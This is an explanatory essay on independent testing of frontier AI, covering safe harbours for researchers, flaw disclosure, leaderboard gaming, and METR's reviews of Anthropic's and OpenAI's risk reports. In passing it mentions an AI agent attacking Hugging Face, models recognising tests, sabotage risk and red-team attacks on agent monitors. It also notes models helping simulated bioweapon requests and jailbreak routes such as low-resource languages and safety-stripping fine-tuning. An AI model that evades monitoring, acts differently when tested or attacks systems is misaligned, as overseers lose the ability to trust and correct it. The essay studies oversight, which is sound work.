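Most public testing starts after a system goes on sale. Outside researchers have bypassed safeguards by writing in languages for which models have little training data. They have also used companies' commercial fine-tuning services to remove models' safety training, with methods the companies couldn't detect. At the 2024 workshop that Freedom to Tinker covered, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind described attacks that made a model reveal personal information from its training data, and others that stole parts of a commercial model. Academics also produced *Gender Shades*, the best-known outside test of face-analysis software.

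Outsiders can compile scorecards without access to a model. The broadest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June, mostly from public documents, and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Seven outside experts, most of them professors, then graded each company from A to F in the areas they knew about, and each expert decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six areas to get each company's overall grade.

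| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
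| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Every company's lowest or joint-lowest grade was for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. OpenAI fell from C+ to C since the previous edition but narrowly led on risk assessment because it tests broadly and works with outside testers. The index recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally.

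The index covers much that a threshold test leaves out. This edition added indicators for military use and for how companies respond to serious incidents, including lawsuits over users' suicides. But the institute can't verify what companies tell it, and it admits it struggles to tell a careless company from a secretive one. Some indicators also reflect the institute's own priorities, such as whether a company answered its survey and whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A single letter grade also discourages debate, although readers can consult the published evidence and weigh it differently. They can't see how far the seven experts disagreed, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

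### Legal safe harbours

People who attack a model without permission usually break the company's terms of service, which typically forbid jailbreaks and other ways around safeguards. The company can then close their accounts without giving a reason. By March 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who had found what he called a "visual plagiarism problem" in its product, and he had to pay for each new account.

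A company could also sue. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil claims against people who exceed their authorised access to a computer, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows civil claims against people who bypass technical locks on copyrighted work. Longpre and colleagues therefore proposed that companies make two commitments.

Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue anyone who does research in good faith and follows its rules for reporting flaws. Longpre and colleagues insist that the company not be the only judge of good faith, a role that Meta and Anthropic had kept for themselves. Under a technical safe harbour, the company tries not to penalise researchers' accounts, offers a transparent appeals process and restores wrongly suspended accounts. Universities or nonprofits could decide who gets a research account, and would be responsible for any misuse.

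In return, researchers report flaws promptly and leave other people's data alone. They keep the details confidential if publishing them would break the law, and otherwise wait an agreed period, usually 90 days, before publishing. They may have to show afterwards that they followed the rules, so a criminal who claimed to be a researcher would gain nothing. But a company can't protect anyone from criminal charges, so researchers who test whether a model will produce illegal images need the government to protect them.

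Companies and lawmakers have adopted only parts of this proposal. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and to academic safety research, though its exact scope remained unclear. Meta now has bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws) that cover catastrophic risks, according to the Future of Life Institute. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office advised against a copyright exemption for AI safety research. In Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose AI does more for outside evaluators whom companies invite than for other researchers. Companies that sign it agree not to retaliate against the evaluators they give access to, as long as those evaluators follow certain rules.

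### Coordinated flaw disclosure

Someone who finds a flaw also needs to know whom to tell. Carlini told the workshop that his process was to write a paper and post it online. He said that when a flaw affected a model that other companies had built into their products, it wasn't clear whether to tell only the developer or those companies as well.

Over about three decades, cybersecurity researchers settled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker first, gives it time to fix the problem, and then publishes. Public databases list each vulnerability under a standard name, and a common scoring system rates how serious it is.

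*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes an AI equivalent of the coordinated disclosure process for software vulnerabilities. Besides security problems, the flaws it covers can include harm from a system that fails to perform as people expect. The plan has four main parts: fuller model cards, automatic checks on reports, a process for settling disputes, and a scope that grows as people find new uses for a system. The dispute process is more important for AI than for ordinary software because a developer and a researcher may never agree on whether a biased answer counts as a flaw, while programmers can usually agree that a security hole exists once someone has shown it to them.

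In 2023, attendees at the hacking conference DEF CON attacked chatbots from several leading companies in a public red-teaming event. At the next event, in August 2024, the organisers told hackers they would fail to find flaws in the Open Language Model, or OLMo. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), the organisers gave the hackers little direction because they wanted ideas they hadn't thought of themselves, and they also wanted to see how well the reporting process worked with real people. An event like this draws on a wider range of testers than a company could hire, but hackers at a conference are a narrower group than the public, and the organisers still choose the model.

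One attack often works on several companies' AI models, which further complicates disclosure. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends disclosure centres that pass reports on to subscribers by subject. For example, Meta might subscribe to reports about Llama 3.3, and a government agency to reports about cybersecurity. Longpre and a larger group of researchers made similar proposals in 2025. Companies haven't yet built a shared system, and *FLARE-AI* (June 2026) still described the reporting of AI flaws as fragmented.

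### What outsiders can't see

The public can't test models that a company hasn't released, including those it uses only internally. Outsiders also find it hard to interpret a released model's behavior. If a commercial chatbot refuses a request, they may not know whether the model refused, a filter caught the request or the website cut off the answer. Many researchers therefore prefer models they can download, such as Meta's Llama, even though other systems may have more users.

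Companies can also withdraw access. After independent researchers helped expose how the firm Cambridge Analytica had collected Facebook users' data, Facebook tightened its rules for outside apps. Marres and Stark report that several research tools stopped working as a result, so similar investigations became harder.

Longpre and colleagues reply that all types of testing matter, and that they seek protection only for tests of released systems, which affect the most people. That is a fair answer for harms to users. But a safe harbour protects testers without giving them more access than they already have, so the public can't replace embedded assessors or government testers in testing for dangers that arise before release.

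### Dangerous details and weak tests

Someone who finds a way to get bioweapon instructions out of a model shouldn't post it online. The safe-harbour rules take this into account, and Longpre and colleagues note that current terms of service discourage honest researchers from studying weaknesses that criminals exploit anyway. But the 90-day delay comes from software, where the maker can usually fix the flaw. A developer may be unable to fix a jailbreak completely, and it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. An attack that works on several models is even harder to keep secret, because every affected company needs to know about it. For biological weapons, using a small group of vetted testers is safer than inviting the public to test.

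Public tests also vary in quality. Lama Ahmad, who led red teaming at OpenAI, told the workshop that the number of evaluators was growing without any clear way to know which ones to trust, or on what subjects. Openness helps because other people can check a published test. In 2017, for example, the psychologist Michal Kosinski published research claiming that software could predict sexual orientation from photographs of faces. A Princeton psychologist and two Google researchers surveyed 8,000 Americans about things like glasses, beards and make-up, and compared the answers with pictures from dating sites. They argued that the software had picked up how people present themselves in those pictures. *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (Stirling, 2012) argues more generally that public engagement is a way to be more rigorous as well as more democratic. This is plausible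 when someone has the time and skill to check a result, though the result may make headlines before they finish.

### How companies gamed a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by popular vote, shows how companies can game a public test. Anyone can type in a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores that account for the strength of each opponent. The Arena measures what people like, not safety, but companies could game a safety ranking with the same rules in the same way.

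*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 16 more on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google tested 10 on the main site between January and March 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic groups.

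Submitting many versions of a model and keeping only the best score helps a company even if the versions are equally good. Each version gets a limited number of votes, so its score depends partly on luck, and the highest of several scores is higher on average than any one of them. The Bradley-Terry model, however, assumes that nobody has selected the results.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The gap was well within the margin of error, so a company could have gained four places by chance. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. They also simulated the effect, but the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, so the size of the advantage is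 uncertain.

Companies could also learn from the votes. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received less than 30% between them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test closely related to the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks.

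Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they began the study after noticing that their model appeared less often than commercial rivals. This gives them a motive to criticize the Arena, but it doesn't explain the results for the two identical copies.

Members of the public voted in the Arena but had no say over its rules. The organisers decided which companies could test in private, and most voters had no way of knowing. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score permanently, limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time, and list every model it removes. A developer can also pick the best of many results in its own internal tests, where outsiders would be much less likely to find out.

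The Arena's rankings influence other public tests too. The Future of Life Institute used them to help choose which nine companies to grade.

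## Does control over scope and method change the findings?

Who chooses the tests would matter little if every competent tester reached the same conclusions. Defenders of developer testing think a skilled, careful team would usually get about the same answer whoever pays its salaries. Critics think much of the answer is settled before testing starts, because whoever picks the question, the evidence and the pass mark can avoid an unwelcome result without cheating. When METR scored GPT-5.6 Sol, the time horizon ranged from 11 to over 270 hours depending on which of three rules was used. This shows how much one such choice can matter, but not that developers and outsiders choose differently. Finding that out requires comparing what the two groups report.

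### Which harms developers leave out

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of this kind. It covers 186 reports that developers issued with new models between 2018 and 2025, and 248 sources that appeared after release, such as academic papers and public leaderboards. Outsiders alone produced 211 of the post-release sources, developers alone produced 17, and the other 20 came from developers that tested their own models alongside other companies' models.

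The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven kinds of social impact: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, worse performance for some groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A report got 0 for no mention of the subject, 1 for a vague remark that the company checks for a problem, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to make sense of the result. The criteria for environmental and financial costs differed slightly because companies report those as resource use rather than test scores.

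Developers' reports scored lower than outside evaluations in all seven subjects, with overall averages of 0.77 and 2.64. In the researchers' statistical model, developers' odds of a higher score were about one-ninth those of outside evaluators in the subject with the smallest gap, and less than one-hundredth in the subject with the largest.

The average scores of six developers show where their reports are thinnest.

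| Subject | Google | Meta | DeepSeek | OpenAI | Anthropic | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.47 | 1.22 | 0.27 |
| Sensitive content | 2.0 | 1.75 | 1.2 | 1.29 | 1.33 | 0.45 |
| Unequal performance | 1.33 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 1.18 | 0.67 | 1.36 |
| Environment | 1.13 | 2.75 | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Privacy | 1.27 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.0 |
| Financial cost | 0.67 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
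| Labour | 0.67 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.24 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 1.30 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.32 |

Anthropic earned the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, and DeepSeek failed it. But on these seven subjects, DeepSeek's reports contain more detail than Anthropic's. The two scorecards don't contradict each other, because they cover different periods and measure different things. Still, a reader who saw only one would get a very different impression of which company is more open about its models than a reader who saw only the other.

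Developers' reporting has also become less detailed. The average release report scored 1.25 in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, before rising to 0.66 in the next quarter. Environmental reporting fell furthest, from 2.25 to 0.18 between the third quarters of 2022 and 2025. These averages are rough because some quarters include only a handful of models and the companies vary from quarter to quarter. Comparing a company with its own past is more reliable and shows a similar decline. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for its early models, including Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample.

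Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who worked for developers, including nonprofits. One said that bias wasn't a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said companies leave out environmental figures because they don't want to look bad. Sensitive content gets more attention than the other subjects, partly because a chatbot that produces hate speech embarrasses its maker. The interviewees confirmed critics' suspicions about motives, though ten interviews can't show how common those motives are.

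The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 exaggerates the difference between the two groups. The researchers searched for outside studies of each of the seven subjects and kept only the peer-reviewed papers, so most of these were likely to score well. They included developers' reports whether or not they covered any of the subjects. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, not how good the test was, so a detailed report of a poor test could score 3.

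It is harder to explain away reports that omit a topic entirely. Only about 8% of developers' release reports (15 of 186) mentioned data and moderation labour at all. Outsiders did little better on this subject, because only the developer knows whom it hired and what it paid them. Outside researchers can test a model for bias, but they can't work out its carbon emissions unless someone tells them where the data centre is.

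Reuel and colleagues excluded the reports that METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute produce in cooperation with developers, because those reports cover other dangers, such as biological weapons. The outsiders developers invite therefore mostly study risks that developers already track. Researchers who choose their own subjects provide most of the wider coverage.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

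The social-impact study shows that outsiders ask different questions, but it can't show whether they would answer the same question differently. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are better evidence on that, because in each one METR judged a claim Anthropic had already made.

The series began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Sabotage here means harmful action a model takes on its own that contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and METR agreed.

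METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026. Anthropic shared an unredacted copy, and METR also used its own evidence, including the model's time horizon and early results from unreleased tests. According to PulseAugur's machine-written digest, *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*, METR had two main reservations: the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened Anthropic's evidence that the model behaves well, and some misbehaviour might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic sent METR a revised report during the review, and METR expected the public version to be updated to match.

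METR was much more critical in May. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim.

Many of METR's objections concerned a survey in which Anthropic had asked staff about their use of the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, too few answer options and poorly worded questions. Its own earlier research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to questions like these. Anthropic had mistakenly counted one missing response as a "no". Anthropic's argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up AI research considerably before it could do all the work, which might be dangerous too.

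METR still agreed that the risk was very low because it had evidence from outside the report, including its own evaluations and the fact that nobody had publicly reported the model automating a major field in the months since its release. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. In its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR took account of changes Anthropic planned to make and still judged the argument inadequate.

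Both sides can cite this case. Anthropic's conclusion held up when a critical outsider examined it, as defenders of developer testing would expect. But the outsider had to look beyond Anthropic's chosen evidence before agreeing. A reviewer allowed to check only Anthropic's report might have told the public that the company was wrong about the risk. If the model had been more dangerous, the same weak survey could have supported false reassurance about the risk.

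### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

A company that writes its own risk report can still publish findings that embarrass it, as Anthropic did in its next report, in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, describes what changed in the 186-page document. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low" but was less confident in it, because its models now did too well on its best tests for the scores to reveal much. It also disclosed a gap in its chemical and biological filters that it had missed for eleven months.

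METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the first in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarized METR's position as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

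The second review, published on 5 November, used far more private data and again ended in partial agreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Part of this disagreement was about how to describe the speed-up from AI. In the public report, Anthropic said AI had made its research much faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less definite in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private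 version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Both descriptions are accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but a reader of the public report could reasonably have imagined a speed-up of 1.3 or 1.5. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR had read the same evidence and thought that Anthropic's summary left out something important. It hadn't found a mistake in the calculation or run a better experiment.

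On the same day, METR published a separate assessment that put Anthropic's pace of improvement in October at around twice its earlier rate. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of its conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Insiders and outsiders who see the same private data may not disagree much about what it means, but the public sees what the company chooses to write about it.

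METR broadly accepted Anthropic's estimate of the risk in all five reviews, which counts in favour of developer testing. But METR was reviewing arguments that Anthropic had built. Reviewing an existing argument works well for finding errors in it, such as a miscounted survey answer, but poorly for finding dangers missing from it.

METR's staff have also attacked developers' systems. METR's *Novedades*, the Spanish edition of its news page, lists two such exercises in 2026, each lasting three weeks. One was the March attack on Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents. In the other, which METR reported in October, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's monitoring system. Both exercises uncovered several new vulnerabilities. A reviewer who had only read a description of the monitoring would probably have missed them. This doesn't prove that the companies' own teams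 were careless, because people who hunt for weaknesses usually find some.

### Advice on gpt-oss, within OpenAI's limits

OpenAI gave METR a narrower task in 2025. It asked outsiders, including METR, to review its tests of a version of gpt-oss, its downloadable model, that it had deliberately made as dangerous as it could. METR published its account of the review that October.

OpenAI would consider advice on how to bring out the model's dangerous abilities or on adding tests. The advice had to concern catastrophic risk and be something OpenAI could follow within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had also invited advice on safeguards. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. OpenAI's experiments covered biological and chemical weapons and hacking but not AI self-improvement, the third danger it tracks.

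The review also assumed an attacker with limited resources. OpenAI's terms didn't cover, for example, a biology start-up doing extensive further training on the model and then publishing its version for anyone to use. That seems a realistic way for a downloadable model to become more dangerous.

METR made 17 recommendations within these limits.

| Type of recommendation | Made by METR | Implemented, by METR's count |
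|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| More tests and benchmarks | 6 | 2 |
| Requests for other information | 3 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |

OpenAI said it had incorporated nine of the 17 recommendations, while METR's figures add up to eight. Of the six recommendations METR had marked as urgent, it counted five as implemented and one as partly addressed. OpenAI improved existing tests more readily than it added new ones, though the numbers are small and new tests are harder to finish in 14 business days.

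Some of the advice clearly improved the work. Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can spot errors in laboratory instructions. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten experts on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so METR thought a model's score on this test might decide whether OpenAI classed it as High in biology. METR asked for extra checks on the test. An earlier version of the test turned out to overestimate performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran every model again. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss on laboratory protocols with deliberate errors to prepare it better for the test.

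METR had less success when it asked for clear criteria for classing a model as High, such as which groups of experts the model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it used a holistic process. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share the thresholds, its reasons for them or how it had recorded them. METR could help make the score more accurate without learning what score would have changed OpenAI's decision.

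OpenAI also had to approve METR's account before publication, and it asked for one material edit. METR had described differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version to show how OpenAI had responded on the pass mark. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential, so it asked METR to remove the passage. METR did so and said its conclusions hadn't changed. The edit was small, but it removed evidence about the one urgent request that OpenAI hadn't fully met.

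### Two rivals test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, so neither company could choose the questions its own models were asked. The tests ran with some external safeguards switched off, and both companies published their results that August.

Anthropic tested for behaviour such as flattery and willingness to help with misuse, and found OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, at least as well behaved overall as its own models. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which sometimes cooperated with simulated users who asked for help with biological weapons or terrorist attacks. OpenAI's tests included factual questions that can lead a model to make things up. Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some of these tests. o3 and o4-mini declined less often but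 gave more false answers.

A tester who cared most about false statements would have preferred Claude on that last test, and one who wanted a useful assistant might have preferred o3. The companies disagreed more about which behaviour to examine than about the facts. Customers were already using these models, so no launch depended on the results. A company might be less willing to let a rival test a model a week before its release.

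### An audit law that employers can decide doesn't apply

The developer usually also decides whether a test is needed. New York City has tried a similar arrangement with hiring software. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers automated tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the employer's three duties: to hire an independent auditor to check the tool for bias every year, to post a summary of the results online, and to tell candidates about the tool.

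The auditor's main calculation divides the rate at which the tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. In American employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 counts as a possible sign of discrimination.

*Null Compliance* (2024) tested whether job applicants could find these audits. Its 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (fewer than 5%) and notices to candidates from 13.

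Nobody can tell from these counts how many employers broke the law. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their software. If they decide it doesn't, they don't have to publish anything, including their reasons. An applicant can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing has no such tool, has read the law narrowly or is ignoring it. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the study, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

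The auditor also has a lot of freedom once an employer accepts that the law applies. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let the auditor or a standards body decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can also leave out certain periods of past data if it discloses this.

Enforcement has been weak. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection looked at 32 companies and found one possible violation. State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli's office then examined the same companies and found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The comptroller's December 2025 report called the department's enforcement "ineffective". The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The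 city has since promised to look for violations more actively. Employers risk fines of $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation, but the fines are unlikely to deter many of them if violations are rarely found.

The two inspections are a rare case of separate teams checking the same companies against the same law. Neither inspector had a product to sell or launch, yet one found at least 17 times as many possible violations as the other. Commercial interest can't easily explain that gap, which probably came from how hard and how well each team looked. Moving tests from developers to governments may therefore not be enough to make them rigorous.

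Hiring software is much simpler than a frontier AI model, and the New York employers are mostly customers of the companies that make it. Still, AI companies have similar discretion when they decide whether a model has crossed the threshold that triggers their own strictest rules. Illinois's new audit law, which applies to frontier developers above a fixed level of revenue, leaves less room for this discretion.

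### What a fair comparison would need

AI developers chose the cases that involve them, which weakens the evidence. Anthropic invited METR to review its risk reports, OpenAI decided what METR could recommend for gpt-oss, and the two companies agreed to test each other. Nobody knows what outsiders would have found where they weren't invited. The record would make developers look more reliable than they are if they invite reviewers mainly when they expect a good result, and less reliable if they ask for help where they feel least certain.

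METR also carried out most of these reviews, so the results reflect METR's own standards and skill as much as they reflect outside review in general. A stricter reviewer might have rejected more of Anthropic's conclusions, and a less skilled one might have missed the counting error.

Blind parallel tests would give a clearer answer. Someone other than the developer would pick the models and safety claims to test, ideally by lottery. The developer's team and an outside team would test the same version of each model with the same amount of time, computing power and access. Each team would record its pass mark in advance and submit its results before seeing the other's. An outside body would then publish both sets of results.

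If each team simply used its own method, a difference in their results could come from who did the testing or from who chose the method. Each team should therefore test every claim twice, once with the scope and method set by the developer and once with those set by the outsiders. If the teams agreed whenever they used the same scope and method, but their results changed when the scope and method did, then control over these would explain the difference. If they disagreed even under identical conditions, the cause would more likely be their skill, effort or incentives. Ideally, different testers would carry out each round, so that nobody could apply what they had learned from the first.

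The teams would need to do this for many claims. Two careful teams will sometimes disagree by chance, so a single disagreement, however striking, would prove little.

Even a clear disagreement wouldn't show which team was right. To have a known answer to check against, the organisers could plant faults in some of the models, such as a hidden tendency to cheat or a safeguard that fails in one language, and count how many each team found. They would also need some models without planted faults, to catch a team that reported faults in every model. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

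Few developers are likely to volunteer unreleased models for an experiment that might embarrass them. The EU's AI Office may be best placed to run a similar experiment, because it can demand access to a model. But it needs legal grounds for each evaluation, so it couldn't choose the models entirely at random.

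## Can an assessor be independent when the developer controls access?

An assessor can depend on a developer without taking its money. To study an unreleased model, the assessor needs the developer's permission, help from its staff and, if the work is to continue, an invitation to come back. A harsh report might put these at risk, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient even if everyone involved is honest.

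The developer's control over access puts pressure mainly on the assessor's judgement calls. An assessor can choose the milder of two accurate descriptions, leave a gap in the data unchallenged, or spend its last week on a question the developer is comfortable with. Each choice is defensible by itself, and a reader of the report would struggle to spot the pattern.

A field of assessors can also become more lenient without any assessor lowering its standards. Suppose ten firms review AI systems, some strict and some lenient, and none changes its findings to please a client. If developers invite back the firms whose reports they liked, the strict firms lose work and eventually close, leaving a group that is more lenient on average than the original ten.

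An assessor that depends on a developer for access has a reason to soften its criticism, but it also has a reputation to protect. People will stop trusting an assessor that approves a system which later causes harm, and a developer gains little from the approval of an assessor nobody trusts. How far dependence distorts a report therefore depends on how likely the assessor is to lose access if it criticizes the developer, how valuable that access is, and how much a mistaken report would damage the assessor's reputation. In AI, access is very valuable because so few companies build the most advanced models. Mistakes may also take years to discover, because many of the dangers that assessors study are rare disasters.

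METR and Redwood Research have described this pressure in their own work. In August 2026 they published an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that they changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing from OpenAI, but stood by their findings. They also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, so a fee can't explain its concern.

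### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that dependence changes what reviewers report comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and send the results to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on the experiment, which covered 473 plants, and published the results in 2013 in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

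They picked about half of the plants at random for a new system, which differed from the old one in several ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could no longer choose.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Engineers went back to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if the back-checks showed that their readings were accurate.

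The other plants kept the old system, and the researchers took separate measurements there too. Auditors' readings at these plants clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% actually did.

The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters.

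Because the researchers chose the plants by lottery, the new system almost certainly caused these changes. But they introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. If payment was the main thing that compromised auditors in Gujarat, AI assessors who refuse fees have already solved most of the problem, but not if the main cause was that plants chose their auditors.

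AI assessors such as METR and Apollo also have more bargaining power than Gujarat's auditors, who sold a routine service that many competitors could supply. A developer that wants a credible opinion on deception by AI models has only a few organisations to choose from. And a nonprofit whose donors want it to find dangers has less reason to hide them.

But lenient assessments are harder to catch in AI. A second engineer can check a reading by measuring the same chimney, but there is no comparable measurement for an AI assessor's most important conclusions, such as whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. The fall in pollution may also have no equivalent in AI. Plants had reason to cut their emissions because a regulator could penalise them for a bad reading, and most AI developers face no similar penalty for a bad assessment.

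### Industry-funded drug studies

Medicine has far more data on sponsorship, though no experiment as clean as Gujarat's. In 2017, Andreas Lundh and colleagues published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. They combined 75 papers that each compared studies of drugs or medical devices according to who funded them.

Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion overall (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of the sponsored ones did.

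Sponsored studies looked no worse on most standard checks for bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. They did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. However, their conclusions matched their results less often. A sponsor can influence a study in ways the standard checks miss, such as comparing its drug with a weak dose of a rival's, choosing which outcomes to measure, or leaving a disappointing study unpublished.

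The review can't show that sponsorship caused the difference, because companies may pay for studies of products they already expect to work. The size of the effect also doesn't apply to AI, where a developer may not mind a report that its model is alarmingly capable, since that can impress investors.

Checking how carefully someone ran a study isn't enough for AI either. A well-run assessment can still mislead if the developer chose the question or decided what the assessor could see. Lundh and colleagues studied funding, but a developer can make both choices without paying anyone. The terms of assessors' access therefore matter at least as much as who pays them.

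### What the companies wanted in return for access

In an early example of such terms, METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer of 2026 by attacking it. According to Reuters, their two researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied them on site and gave them devices they couldn't take away. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, although they could in some earlier evaluations. They expected more transparency in future.

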